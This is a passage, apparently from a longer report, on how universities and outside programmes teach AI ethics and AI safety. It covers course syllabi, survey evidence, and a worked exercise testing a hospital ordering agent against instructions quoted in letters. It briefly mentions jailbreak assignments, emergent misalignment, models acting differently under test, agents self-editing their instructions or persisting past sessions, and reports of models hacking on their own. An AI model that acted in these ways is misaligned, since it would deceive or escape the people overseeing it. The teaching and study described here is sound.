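The main constraint is the philosophers' time. One person can run three or four modules a term, which is about as much work as teaching two discussion groups. At that rate, a department with 20 courses a term would need five to seven philosophers to put a module in each. Even Harvard could not staff the programme with its own philosophy PhD students alone, since they also had philosophy courses to teach, so it added postdoctoral researchers. The programme also needed someone senior to train them and administrators to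 coordinate the two departments. A small college with no philosophy PhD students would find this much harder.

### A module on discrimination

The module for Harvard's introductory machine learning course starts with theories of what makes discrimination wrong. On one theory, discrimination means treating people differently because of their group. On another, it means keeping a disadvantaged group in a lower position, even through a rule that never mentions the group. Students then consider an employer whose hiring procedure has a sound business reason but produces results that correlate with race, partly because of past injustice. The procedure might count as discrimination on the second theory but not the first.

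The class then discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will commit another crime and informs judges' decisions on parole. Students learn that different definitions of fairness can conflict, as Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016. Arithmetic is enough to show a simple version of this result. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A will reoffend but only 20 in group B will.

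| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags as dangerous | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who do reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders the program catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people it wrongly flags | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The program looks fair on two measures, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, no useful program that sometimes flags people wrongly can make all three percentages equal. A more accurate model would reduce the conflict, but somebody would still have to decide which kind of unfairness is worst.

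For the assignment, students design a hiring algorithm that disadvantages some groups less and also benefits the labour market, and they defend their choices. This is more demanding than a typical textbook exercise because students have to work out the objective themselves. But the task assumes that an algorithm will do the hiring, so a student who thinks it shouldn't has no obvious place to say so.

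Other modules at Harvard left that choice more open. In a course on networks, students debated whether Facebook had any duty to suppress false news and how it might do so. In a design course, they considered whether they would be obliged to make their final project usable by people with disabilities if they sold it. Students in a safety module could use the same format to discuss whether anyone should sell the project at all.

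### What the syllabi contain

In 2020, researchers at the universities of Colorado and Maryland published two studies of what such courses cover. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) analysed 115 syllabi for separate technology ethics courses and found a wide range of topics. Most of the courses aimed to teach students to recognise ethical problems, evaluate them and argue for a position. The syllabi came from a public list where lecturers had posted their own, so the sample probably favours lecturers who are active online and comfortable sharing their material.

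Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020), in *More Than "If Time Allows"*, looked more closely at AI. They read the syllabi or descriptions of 31 separate AI ethics courses at 22 American universities and 20 technical AI courses at 12. The separate courses covered these topics:

| Topic | Share of the 31 courses |
|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 87% |
| Automation and robots | 71% |
| Law and policy | 55% |
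| Philosophy and morality | 45% |
| Consequences of algorithms, such as propaganda | 45% |
| Privacy | 32% |
| The future of AI | 26% |
| The history of AI | 19% |

Safety is not on the list, but Garrett and colleagues left out extra categories that appeared in fewer than five syllabi, so a few courses may have taught it under that name. Some courses covered related subjects under other headings, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars under automation. Others discussed superintelligence or threats to human existence. Students could hear about very large dangers in these classes without learning a method for analysing even small ones.

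The 20 technical courses were unusual in mentioning ethics. Garrett and colleagues took them from Jeffrey Saltz and colleagues' survey of 186 courses in AI, machine learning and data science at 20 leading American departments. Only 12% of the technical courses in that survey mentioned an ethical topic, even though the researchers counted generously. But a lecturer may discuss ethics without putting it in the syllabus.

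Most of the 20 courses left ethics until the last two classes. One mentioned it on the first day, and another listed it for discussion only "if time allows". As with the last chapters of AI textbooks, a few slow weeks earlier in the term could leave no time for it. The usual topics were bias, fairness and privacy, which a lecturer can also teach as mathematics.

More recent reviews assess how well courses teach ethics, although their samples are small. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, collected 24 syllabi, 18 of them for graduate courses, from 16 American institutions. They had a language model score each syllabus from 0 to 3 on 20 criteria in four roles, including a head of department and an external reviewer. The criteria cover inclusive teaching and the treatment of fairness, so a course could score full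 marks without mentioning accidents. Agreement among the four roles is weak evidence that a score is right, because the same model played all of them.

*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026) examined six AI courses in depth as the first part of a larger project. All six covered harms such as bias, surveillance and job losses. The most technical courses often explained better how a system causes harm but gave less attention to the workplaces that use it, while those with the strongest social criticism often left out the technical cause. The courses that best combined the two had students analyse one case or project from both sides. Six courses are too few to represent the field, but the pattern fits the Therac-25 case, in which students need to understand both the software fault and the company that ignored warnings.

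### Interest and confidence

At Harvard, students filled in a short survey after each module. In the nine courses for which Grosz and colleagues report results, at least 80% of those who replied agreed that the module was interesting. In most courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. These are good results for a class that students had not chosen to take.

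Answers varied more between courses when the survey asked whether the session had helped students think more clearly about the moral issues. In a data systems course 100% agreed, compared with only 60% in the introductory AI course. All five percentages for the AI course are multiples of 20, which suggests that very few students replied, perhaps as few as five. Students are also not well placed to judge whether their own thinking has become clearer.

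The University of Toronto has studied confidence more systematically. Its programme began with 400 students, and within about four years computer science courses with ethics modules had more than 8,000 enrolments a year, according to *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics*. In a 2022 study summarised on the university's *Publications and Presentations* page, Diane Horton and colleagues added two modules to a second programming course. Students' interest in ethics and their confidence in noticing, raising and discussing ethical problems both rose significantly afterwards. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, the Toronto team also compares students who take modules with a control group who do not. This comparison helps to rule out the possibility that all students become more confident over a semester, with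 or without modules.

The Northeastern study found similar gains in autumn 2021. Modules of no more than two class periods improved students' attitudes, their motivation to deal with ethical problems and their expectation that they could. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results.

Harvard's designers expected the effects of modules to compound as students encountered them in successive courses. Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, tested something close to this and concluded that more is not necessarily better. The first module raised students' self-rated confidence, but further modules in the same semester did not raise it further. Confidence fell between semesters and returned to its earlier level after another module. On this evidence, a module works like a reminder,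 and a department might do better to run one every semester than three in the same semester. The finding concerns self-ratings, though, and students' skill could keep growing after their confidence has levelled off.

In safety work, confidence without skill could do harm. A graduate who feels able to assess a hospital's drug-ordering agent after two classes may be less likely to consult a safety engineer than one who knows the subject is difficult.

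### Tests of reasoning

Jayapal and colleagues asked students to complete a task as well as rate themselves. In spring 2024, they added ethics to a graduate machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder through lectures, a team project and all four homework assignments. In one assignment, students predicted breast cancer survival and discussed whether the model would work equally well for different groups. Of the 86 students in the course, 38 completed a survey at the start, 66 completed one at the end, and 33 completed both.

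The survey had 28 statements, such as "Humans should always review the decisions the AI is making", which students rated from −3 to +3. Scores on the four groups of related statements did not change significantly, partly because there was little room for improvement. On statements about designing AI ethically, students already averaged 2.5 at the start.

Students also wrote reviews of three imaginary systems. In one, software trained on X-rays from a single private hospital estimates how badly COVID-19 has damaged a patient's lungs, and doctors use the estimate to choose treatment. The researchers sorted the students' concerns into seven themes, such as privacy and human oversight, and graded the depth of each from 0 for no mention to 3 for a complex analysis. Average depth rose from 1.40 to 1.60. Among the 33 students who wrote both times, the gain was 0.285, with a plausible range of about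 0.06 to 0.51.

The study is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but still weak. It had no control group, and students answered the same questions both times, so practice could explain some of the gain. The researchers could not tell whether students had used AI to write their essays. They also dropped fairness from their analysis of the essays because pairs of markers agreed only about half the time on how deeply a student had discussed it. A university would probably have the same problem grading thousands of answers about fairness.

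Students explained their concerns more fully, but the number of themes they raised hardly changed (1.69 before and 1.74 after). The same result would be disappointing in a hazard analysis, where omissions matter most.

A newer module changed attitudes somewhat more. In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) gave three lectures on the ethics and regulation of AI in a graduate computing ethics course at Virginia Tech. They surveyed 44 students before the lectures and 30 after. Responses to six of the 14 statements changed significantly, when fewer than one such change would be expected by chance. Students worried more about AI and felt more able to discuss its regulation. Still, Weichert and colleagues concluded that a small classroom intervention does not easily alter fundamental attitudes.

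### What students do at work

Many Toronto students take work placements during their degree, which gives researchers a way to study conduct. In 2024, Horton and colleagues reported on whether students who had taken ethics modules learned more about ethics on their own, recognised ethical problems better at work, and found the modules useful there. The results suggested that modules can have these effects, but they called for further study. Students' own reports are a limited guide to conduct, because students who miss an ethical problem at work cannot report missing it.

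The university also describes a former student who organised an event on electronic waste disposal during an internship and credits the modules with shaping her approach. The event is an example of actual conduct, but she might have organised it without taking the modules. Researchers could learn more by asking placement supervisors whether each student had questioned a design before its release, without telling the supervisors who had taken a module.

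Abdalla and colleagues studied how computing graduates decide where to apply for work. They surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught AI ethics in some form. Respondents named companies they had applied to, ranked what mattered to them in a job, and then said how concerned they were about five issues, including military work and invasion of privacy. The researchers asked respondents to explain if they objected strongly to military work but had applied to a company with military contracts.

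Most students surveyed ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Those who had acted against their stated views often said that they needed money or that every employer was unethical in some way. One said they would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. People who answer unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so other students may care even less about ethics when they apply for jobs.

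The survey does not show that ethics teaching failed, because it had no comparison group of students without such teaching, who might have ranked ethics even lower. Choosing an employer is also different from designing a product. A graduate who joins a weapons company for the salary might still analyse hazards carefully there. The survey's five issues did not include whether a company's products were safe.

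### Who should teach ethics?

In *You Can't Sit With Us* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and Razvan Amironesei argue that the problem is who controls the teaching. They reviewed education research and AI ethics syllabi and concluded that computing reduces ethics to what its own methods can handle and shuts out the humanities and social sciences. Students then come to see the technologist as an "ethical unicorn" who can deal with every ethical problem without help from other disciplines.

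A student can calculate every percentage in the COMPAS table correctly without asking how anyone knows who reoffended. Researchers usually count someone as reoffending if the police arrest them again, but the police don't watch every neighbourhood equally closely. If they make more arrests in group A's neighbourhoods for the same behaviour, the figure of 50 is wrong, and no fairness formula will reveal it. A criminologist would probably raise this problem early on.

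The syllabus studies give Raji and colleagues some support. Only two of the 31 AI ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues read mentioned traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism, although many covered philosophy in some form. But students who are taught a theory won't necessarily use it. In a 2022 study that Abdalla and colleagues cite, Hedayati-Mehdiabadi gave students in a computing ethics course imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to deliver software that might have bugs to meet a deadline. Few referred to the theories they had learned.

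People who run jointly taught programmes can reply that they already share authority. At Harvard, a philosopher leads the session while the computer scientist attends. Northeastern's philosophy department, computing college and ethics institute run its modules together. Grosz and colleagues justify joint teaching by saying that computer science covers what people can build, while ethics and related disciplines cover what they should build. They also found that working together eased philosophers' worries about the technical material and computer scientists' reluctance to discuss ethics with students.

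Trystan Goetze, then at Harvard, argued in 2023 that the choice between a separate ethics course and a module inside a technical course matters less than how closely the two disciplines work together. A guest lecture by a philosopher does not integrate them if it has no connection to the rest of the course. Goetze thought programmes should at least combine the methods of both disciplines, and experiment with teaching that might change computer science itself.

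This answers only part of the criticism. A philosopher who visits for one or two sessions has little say over the other 25, and philosophy is only one of the disciplines that Raji and colleagues want to include. However, a course's own lecturer can work ethics into it more thoroughly than an outsider easily can. At Colorado, the machine learning lecturer designed the material with a specialist in science education and put ethical questions into every homework assignment. A department probably needs outsiders to notice what computer scientists miss and lecturers to keep teaching ethics for the rest of the term.

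A safety module would raise the same dispute over who has the expertise to teach it. Neither a philosopher nor a machine learning lecturer is likely to know how to check a fault tree or how nurses actually record doses on a night shift. A safety engineer and a pharmacist might be the best guests for a class on the hospital's ordering agent.

### From who is harmed to what could go wrong

Ethics modules teach part of what an engineer needs to judge a system's safety. A student who took Harvard's module on discrimination would know to check whether the ordering agent serves Black and white patients equally well. A class that had debated what an algorithm should optimise might have questioned the care-allocation model's use of healthcare costs to measure need.

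The ethics modules give students much more practice in identifying who is harmed than in working out how harm could happen. Of the 14 module topics in Harvard's pilot, eight mention privacy, fairness, discrimination or equality of opportunity, and none mentions hazards, accidents or safety. The module in the course on autonomous robots was about robots and work. Two others, on morally responsible software engineering and verifiably ethical software, may have come closer to safety.

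Self-driving cars show the difference. One of the two Harvard electives discusses how a car should behave when a collision is unavoidable. That is a serious moral question, but it arises only after the attempt to keep the car safe has failed. A safety engineer would ask how the car got into that position. A car that brakes hard at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres before it stops, and at 30 it travels about 5. Slowing down beside a row of parked cars could prevent many of the dilemmas students debate.

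Some assignments ask students to test a claim. After their lectures, Weichert and colleagues let small groups choose between aligning a model with an ethical principle and "jailbreaking" one, which means getting it to produce something its developers tried to prevent. A single success is a counterexample to the developer's safety claim, but 100 failed attempts show very little, because an attacker can try thousands. A teacher could ask students to explain that difference, but in the pilot they got credit just for completing the assignment.

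In a course at the University of Amsterdam, graduate students try to reproduce published research on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) describes two years of teaching it. Students learn that a published number may depend on a setting that nobody reported, a useful lesson for anyone who later has to read a supplier's test results. The evidence they examine is mostly about models, though. To check a hospital's safety case, they would also have to find out whether pharmacists actually catch nine in ten dangerous orders.

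A department could add this kind of practice using Harvard's format, with a safety engineer instead of a philosopher teaching one session of a machine learning course. The engineer could give students the design of the ordering agent, including the pharmacist and the pump. For the assignment, students would list the ways a patient could receive an overdose, name the evidence that would show each one was under control, and recommend whether the hospital should use the agent. The Toronto results suggest repeating the exercise in a later semester, preferably with a different system, so that students have to look for new hazards instead of remembering the old ones.

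## University courses and outside programmes in AI safety

Some universities now offer separate courses on AI safety, giving students a semester to study questions that a visiting safety engineer would have to cover in one class. Like separate ethics courses, these courses are usually electives. Much of the material comes from non-profits and student groups, which taught the subject before most computer science departments did.

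### What the courses cover

Max Lamparth created Stanford's undergraduate course CS120 and is its listed instructor. The autumn syllabus (Stanford, 2025) starts with human preferences and ends with how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. Elad Hazan taught a seminar at Princeton, *AI Safety & Alignment*, in autumn 2023, according to his *Teaching* page. Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025). Singapore Management University offers an undergraduate course, *AI Safety*. Tan and colleagues describe two more courses, at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, in their survey of safety teaching.

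| Course | Level and preparation | Topics | What students do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Undergraduate, with an optional machine learning recap | Preferences, data, attacks, interpretability, evaluation, governance | Weekly quizzes, a final project (a third of the grade) and two peer reviews (a twelfth) |
| Princeton COS 597Q | Graduates and undergraduates with a machine learning course | Existential and social risks, alignment methods, economic effects | Read and present papers |
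| Berkeley student-led course | Undergraduate | Introduction to AI safety | Readings, reflections and two or three small projects |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Graduate | Unfamiliar data, privacy, poisoned training data, jailbreaks | Assignments and projects |
| Harvard CS 2881R | Graduate level, with machine learning, probability, proofs and Python | Training, security, deception, interpretability, economics, military uses | An entry assignment and two research projects |
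| SMU CS427 | Undergraduate | Attacks, hidden backdoors, bias, privacy | Attack AI systems, measure their risks and reduce them |

India's NPTEL, a government-funded platform for free university courses, has offered *Responsible and Safe AI Systems*, taught by lecturers from IIIT Hyderabad and IIT Madras. Anyone can enrol, so the course can reach students whose own universities have nobody to teach the subject.

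None of these courses appears to be compulsory for every computer science student. In Harvard's course evaluation (2025), 22 students said they took Barak's course as an elective and 14 said it met a department requirement. Those 14 were probably using it to meet a general requirement for advanced courses, since Harvard had never offered the course before.

SMU organises its course around how engineers can evaluate the risk of a given AI system and how they can reduce that risk if the system may be unsafe. A hospital would ask both questions about an ordering agent it had already bought. Neither prompts students to ask whether the hospital needs an agent that places orders by itself, or whether a program that drafts them might be enough.

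In *Call for suggestions*, Barak proposed a wider course that would cover bias, misuse and loss of control, and learn from aviation and drug safety. His schedule includes lessons from software security, such as using several layers of defence, but lists no session on hazard analysis or safety cases.

Students applying to Harvard's first AI safety course had to complete an assignment, as Barak explained in his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025). They had to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, writes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. The class had fewer than 70 students.

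For the midterm project, students reproduced a result from one of five papers and then changed something, such as the model or the prompt wording, to see whether the result still held. The final project was a five-to-ten-page paper and a poster. One group on Harvard's list of student projects studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Rinberg thinks many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities are well placed to find out when those methods stop working.

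These projects, like the Amsterdam course in which students reproduce published research, give practice in checking claims, but mostly claims about models rather than whole systems.

Harvard students gave the course an average rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. They rated the feedback on their work lower, at 3.59. One student complained that the course took the industry's safety research "as gospel", and that putting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. This complaint is serious for a safety course because judging a system often means disagreeing with the people who built it.

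Another Princeton course, *COS 598A*, bases 35% of the grade on debates about research papers. Each panel has one presenter, two critics and two proponents. Critics have to look for weaknesses in a paper even if it comes from a company where they would like to work.

### One assignment from start to finish

Tan and colleagues set a final project at Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan that resembles assessing a real system. Each team states a risk and whom it could harm, chooses tests, sets criteria for success, and argues for ways to reduce the risk. A team could do this for the hospital's ordering agent.

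The team begins by stating a risk narrowly enough to test. The agent reads letters from other clinics, and it might mistake an old instruction quoted in one of them, such as "start morphine tonight", for a new order. If the team stated a vaguer risk, such as "the agent may be unreliable", they would not know what to test.

For the test, the team writes realistic letters that each contain an old instruction, and gives them to a copy of the agent that isn't connected to the pharmacy. Any order the copy places because of one of these instructions counts as a failure.

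The team has to set the pass mark before it sees any results. Suppose the hospital receives 73 such letters a year, and the pharmacist catches nine of every ten wrong orders. If the hospital will accept at most one wrong order reaching a patient in ten years, the agent can fail on at most ten of the 730 letters received in that time, or about 1.4%. Since n clean trials support a failure rate below about 3/n, the agent must handle about 220 letters without a failure.

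Suppose the agent fails on two of the 220 letters. It has then failed the test, because two failures in 220 are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8%, at the same 95% confidence. At that rate, about two wrong orders would reach patients in ten years, twice what the hospital will accept. A team with no pass mark might be satisfied with this result, because the observed rate of 0.9% is less than 1.4%. A team also cannot keep adding letters and stop as soon as the numbers look better, because a lucky run would eventually let a bad agent through.

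The team should recommend against letting the agent place orders after reading letters. The team could support a version that only drafts orders for a doctor to sign, but it would have to test that version on new letters and check whether busy doctors really read the drafts.

An honest recommendation also covers what the test left out. Someone who wanted to harm a patient could write a letter designed to fool the agent and try again if it failed, so the 0.9% figure does not predict how often attacks would succeed. A capable model might also behave differently in a test than in real use, a problem that Barak planned to cover in his course.

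A team can do all of this well and still pick a minor risk. A marker could check for this by asking which other risks the team considered and why it chose this one.

### Deciding what an agent may do

Wen and colleagues designed a shorter exercise around a decision that many users of AI agents already face, whether to install a "skill". A skill is an add-on that contains instructions in ordinary language, some settings and perhaps a small program. Unlike a typed request, a skill stays in force until the user removes it, and the agent may interpret its instructions differently each time.

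Twelve undergraduates and 10 graduate students in two cybersecurity courses at the University of Washington Tacoma did the exercise in spring 2026. They imagined browsing a marketplace that offered three skills for an agent. Each skill was useful but gave the agent a kind of authority that a student might overlook.

| Purpose of the skill | What installing it authorises | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
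| Remember what to submit with assignments | The agent adds text to its own instructions, which it will follow later | Save the reminders in a separate file |
| Ask for fewer confirmations during routine tidying | The agent decides which further actions count as approved | List every action it may take without asking |
| Keep to-do reminders active | The agent keeps running, and reading the user's notes, after the work session ends | Make the reminders optional and set an end date |

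The small program in each skill was harmless, so students who checked only the code would find nothing wrong. Students used a worksheet to identify the parts of the skill, find evidence of what it authorised, explain how that could cause harm, and recommend approving it, requiring changes or rejecting it. They had to reach their own decision before running a security scanner, and then reconsidered it after seeing the results.

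In class, students tended to judge a skill safe once they found nothing wrong in its code. They already knew how to review code, but needed help seeing that the danger was in what they were allowing the agent to do.

Eleven of the 22 students completed surveys both before and after. In the first survey, six of the 11 agreed that they could decide what should happen before someone installs a skill. They were more confident on this item than on any other, but only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Wen and colleagues conclude that students' earlier confidence did not mean they were prepared. In the second survey, all 11 agreed that they could make this decision, and six said that auditing a skill includes checking how the agent behaves.

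The survey cannot show whether the recommendations improved. Wen and colleagues did not collect the worksheets as research data, so they could not count how many students changed their minds or tell whether the changes were for the better. They noticed that some students used the scanner's finding to question their own view, while others just reported it.

Each skill produced only one finding and could be repaired, so a student could have done well with little thought by choosing "require changes" every time. A teacher could add one skill that needs no changes and another that no change could make acceptable. The second would give students practice at refusing something useful, which engineers may find harder than asking for changes.

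### Seven weeks at Shibaura

Tan and colleagues taught their course as an elective in 2024, in weekly three-and-a-half-hour sessions over seven weeks. It was a graduate course that also admitted undergraduate exchange students, and 35 students enrolled. They learned how machine learning and generative models work before studying how such systems fail. The course had no coding labs. Students worked in seven groups, and their grade came from attendance (20%), a midterm presentation on a concrete failure (30%) and the final project (50%).

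At the end, 19 students answered an anonymous survey. Eleven said they had "sufficiently achieved" the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, five said they had somewhat achieved it, one was neutral, and two said they had not achieved it at all. Several wanted more technical work or fewer guest lectures. One group later turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

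Of the 19 students who answered the survey, 16 were positive, but another 16 students did not answer. If none of those felt they had learned much, the share would be 16 out of 35, or 46%. The survey also took place only once, so there are no first-week answers for comparison. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test students before and after the course, and that nobody marked the projects blind.

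These are self-ratings, like those in the studies of ethics modules, so even a perfect response rate would not show that students' judgment had improved. The final projects could be better evidence, but students wrote them in groups, with guidance, on topics they had helped to choose.

A university could test a popular course more fairly by choosing students at random from the applicants who met a minimum standard. Those who missed out would then be a comparison group with similar interest and ability. Harvard's staff chose students by their entry assignment, interest and background, so those they turned away probably differed from those they admitted.

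Students in both groups would then individually review the same three designs. One design should be acceptable, one should need a specific change, and one should not go ahead, so that a student who rejects everything gets only one verdict right. Safety engineers would agree on the verdicts in advance and list the hazards in each design. Markers who did not know which students had taken the course would count the hazards each student found, the false alarms, and the verdicts supported with relevant evidence. Students would do this review at the end of the course and again a year later with new designs.

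With about 60 students in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 65% in correct verdicts on one design. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 students in each group, so several universities would have to work together. Such a test would measure what students do in an exam, and they might be less willing to reject a design at work, where a manager is waiting for it.

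### How training grew up outside degrees

For several years, students who wanted to learn about AI safety had to teach themselves or join a group outside their degree. Few lecturers knew the subject, and a university can take a year or more to approve a new course. Outside groups can start sooner because they need only a reading list, some volunteers and a room.

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals* was an early reading list. The people who ran it as a course later founded BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit. According to Tan and colleagues, BlueDot runs groups on alignment and governance in which participants discuss readings and do projects with a mentor.

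Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety thought this left a gap. Its 2022 post *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* warned that people make little progress if they are given only a list of posts and papers. Most existing material also assumed that readers were already unusually open to the idea that AI could threaten human existence, which many machine learning researchers are not. The center's course had lectures, written questions and coding assignments, so a university could adopt it. It began with safety engineering, including failure mode and effects analysis and Leveson's model of accidents, which makes it closer to the Therac-25 lessons than most of the university courses.

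Student groups copy and adapt these materials. The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative (BASIS) runs the Berkeley course and a research programme, and based its policy fellowship partly on a curriculum from Harvard's student group. BAISC, in Bristol, England, uses material from BlueDot and from ARENA, a training programme for research engineers. The eight-week *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)* also adapts BlueDot's courses and focuses on research from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

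Copying an existing reading list lets a handful of volunteers start a course within weeks. It also spreads a few people's choice of readings to students in many places. If the original list has no session on hazard analysis, the copies probably won't have one either.

Two programmes offer more advanced training. ARENA teaches programmers in London for about a month, mainly by having them build and examine models. MATS, which began in 2021, pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for several months. It is small and selective, and people usually apply after learning the basics, often from one of the groups above.

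In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment or on keeping AI under control. If everyone who did not reply had left the field, the share would be about 36%, which is still high for a training programme. However, MATS picks people who already want this career, so many of them might have found such work anyway.

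Like specialist degrees in safety engineering, the outside programmes mainly train specialists. The programmes will help other engineers only if universities use the material in ordinary courses.

### Narrow networks and concentrated funding

Much of the money for this training comes from a few donors. The foundation Good Ventures lists a $227,000 grant for the Berkeley student group, recommended by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. After Rinberg published his account of the Harvard course, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving commented that the organisation might help other universities with the administrative costs of running a version. A foundation can therefore influence what students learn both inside and outside their degrees.

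In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims about how AI will develop. For instance, a student might learn about the subject on a forum, get career advice from one of its members, win a prize judged by another, and take a job with people who hold the same views, all without having to persuade an outsider.

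University courses can bring new people into AI safety, but they also rely on the field's existing networks. The Harvard course schedule lists ten guest speakers. Eight worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two led the safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak wrote that he could get speakers from OpenAI more easily, and a commenter replied that other programmes had found a wider range of speakers by sending cold emails. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who took the course, wrote that one of them also helped run Harvard's AI safety student group.

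In the harshest comment on Rinberg's post, a reader called OpenAI's aim of developing AI that can improve itself extremely dangerous, and worried that such concerns would be dismissed in courses with ties to the company. Another reader replied that the ties were acceptable if the teacher made clear how controversial it is to work for such a company. This reader thought it a bigger problem that people with stronger fears about AI rarely get to teach in computer science departments.

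On his course page, Barak discloses his job at OpenAI as a possible conflict of interest and writes that he would count it a success if graduates went to work on safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. He spent a week on self-improving AI, with readings by sceptics as well as by people who expect it to transform the economy. The disclosure helps, but students still heard mostly from people whose employers were building the systems under discussion. A hospital pharmacist or an accident investigator would have different reasons to trust or distrust a system.

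Supporters of the outside programmes can fairly reply to criticism of their funding that nobody else was paying. Most of the programmes' materials are public, so a lecturer who dislikes the outlook can keep the coding exercises and change the readings. The community's shared beliefs and common funder do not make its claims false, but they do make it more important for students to hear informed criticism. Hazan's Princeton reading list has a section for critics of AI risk. Stanford tells students that white men in high-income countries have written much of the work on existential risk, and that its staff deliberately chose readings from a broader range of scholars. Three of Stanford's seven named guests came from AI companies, and another was Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has criticised computing departments for shutting out other disciplines.

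### Present harms or loss of control?

Teachers disagree about which dangers to cover in limited class time. Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi teaches *Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* at Columbia University. In *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI*, several of her 32 summer students want to know whether AI might become sentient or escape human control. She tells them they need not look to a future superintelligence, because "the harm is happening right now", and turns to hiring, lending and facial recognition.

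Her view comes partly from her own research on a model that predicts pregnancy complications. The data came mostly from white patients, and about 25% were African American. The model performed badly for African American patients, and the team had to adjust the model's results to reduce the bias. Students can study a case like this with real data and check whether a remedy works, which they cannot do with a system that hasn't been built yet.

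A 2023 philosophy course at Queens College in New York instead spent most of its time on the dangers of powerful AI. According to *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, it was open to students of any subject and assumed no knowledge of AI. After three weeks on how AI works, the class read about human extinction, superintelligence and what people owe to future generations. Only one of the 15 weeks covered technical work on alignment, so students would get little practice in testing AI systems.

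The choice depends partly on how likely loss of control is and how soon it might happen, and experts disagree widely about both. Teachers also disagree about what students can usefully learn now. Salleb-Aouissi's approach suits methods that work on today's systems. One counterargument is that these methods may fail when a system is capable enough to work around them, and that engineers will need to have thought about this beforehand.

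*About This Course* explains that roughly the first half of a 2024 graduate course on alignment used idealised models of powerful future AI, because people can say exactly how such models would behave. Students could change the assumptions and see whether the conclusions held, as in the off-switch game. The second half covered practical techniques for language models. Barak, whose course also combined the two kinds of material, feared that students learned less when classes became too philosophical.

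Present and future dangers from AI are becoming harder to separate. Geller (2026), in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, reports that recent cases of AI models hacking by themselves have strengthened the argument for teaching students about AI risks. These cases are small-scale losses of control. They do not show that a future system could take control from people altogether, but even a teacher who covers only documented harms can no longer treat uncontrolled agents as hypothetical.

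The subjects do compete for teaching hours. Hazan left fairness out of his seminar because other Princeton courses covered it, which is reasonable where such courses exist and students take them. A department with room for only one course could choose a case that raises both concerns. For example, a class could check whether the hospital's ordering agent doses Black and white patients equally well, and whether it could bypass the pharmacist to shorten patients' stays. Records of past patients would help with the first check but hardly with the second.

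### Rising interest in 2026

By October 2026, Geller was saying that student interest in AI safety was surging, with American colleges adding classes and professional certificates in AI security. A year earlier, Harvard's course had received about four interest forms for each place, which also suggests strong interest, though filling in a form takes much less commitment than a semester's work.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026), enrolment in computing at four-year American institutions fell by more than 8% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, as job postings for software developers dropped. Meanwhile, students of psychology, music and other subjects were taking AI classes, often to improve their chances of finding work. Purdue has made AI a graduation requirement, and Ohio State requires AI fluency. These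 students will mostly use AI systems or help choose them, so they need to know when not to trust one. A class on writing better prompts may not cover that.

Colleges are also focusing more on security than on safety in general. The programmes that Geller describes prepare students to protect business and government AI systems. A newly funded project at UT San Antonio will teach students to find and fix security flaws in code written by AI, as Clayton (2026) reports in *New funding supports AI safety research and training at UT San Antonio*. Employers already hire people for security work, which makes it easier for a college to justify the cost. But a graduate of such a programme could secure the hospital's ordering agent against intruders without checking what it does when a nurse records a dose late.

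## What research and company culture rewards

When a graduate joins a research group or a company, she learns what her colleagues count as good work by seeing which papers conferences accept, which projects lead to promotion, and which questions make people impatient in meetings. These unwritten norms can reinforce what a safety course taught her or undo it within a year.

### An attempt to reform AI from within

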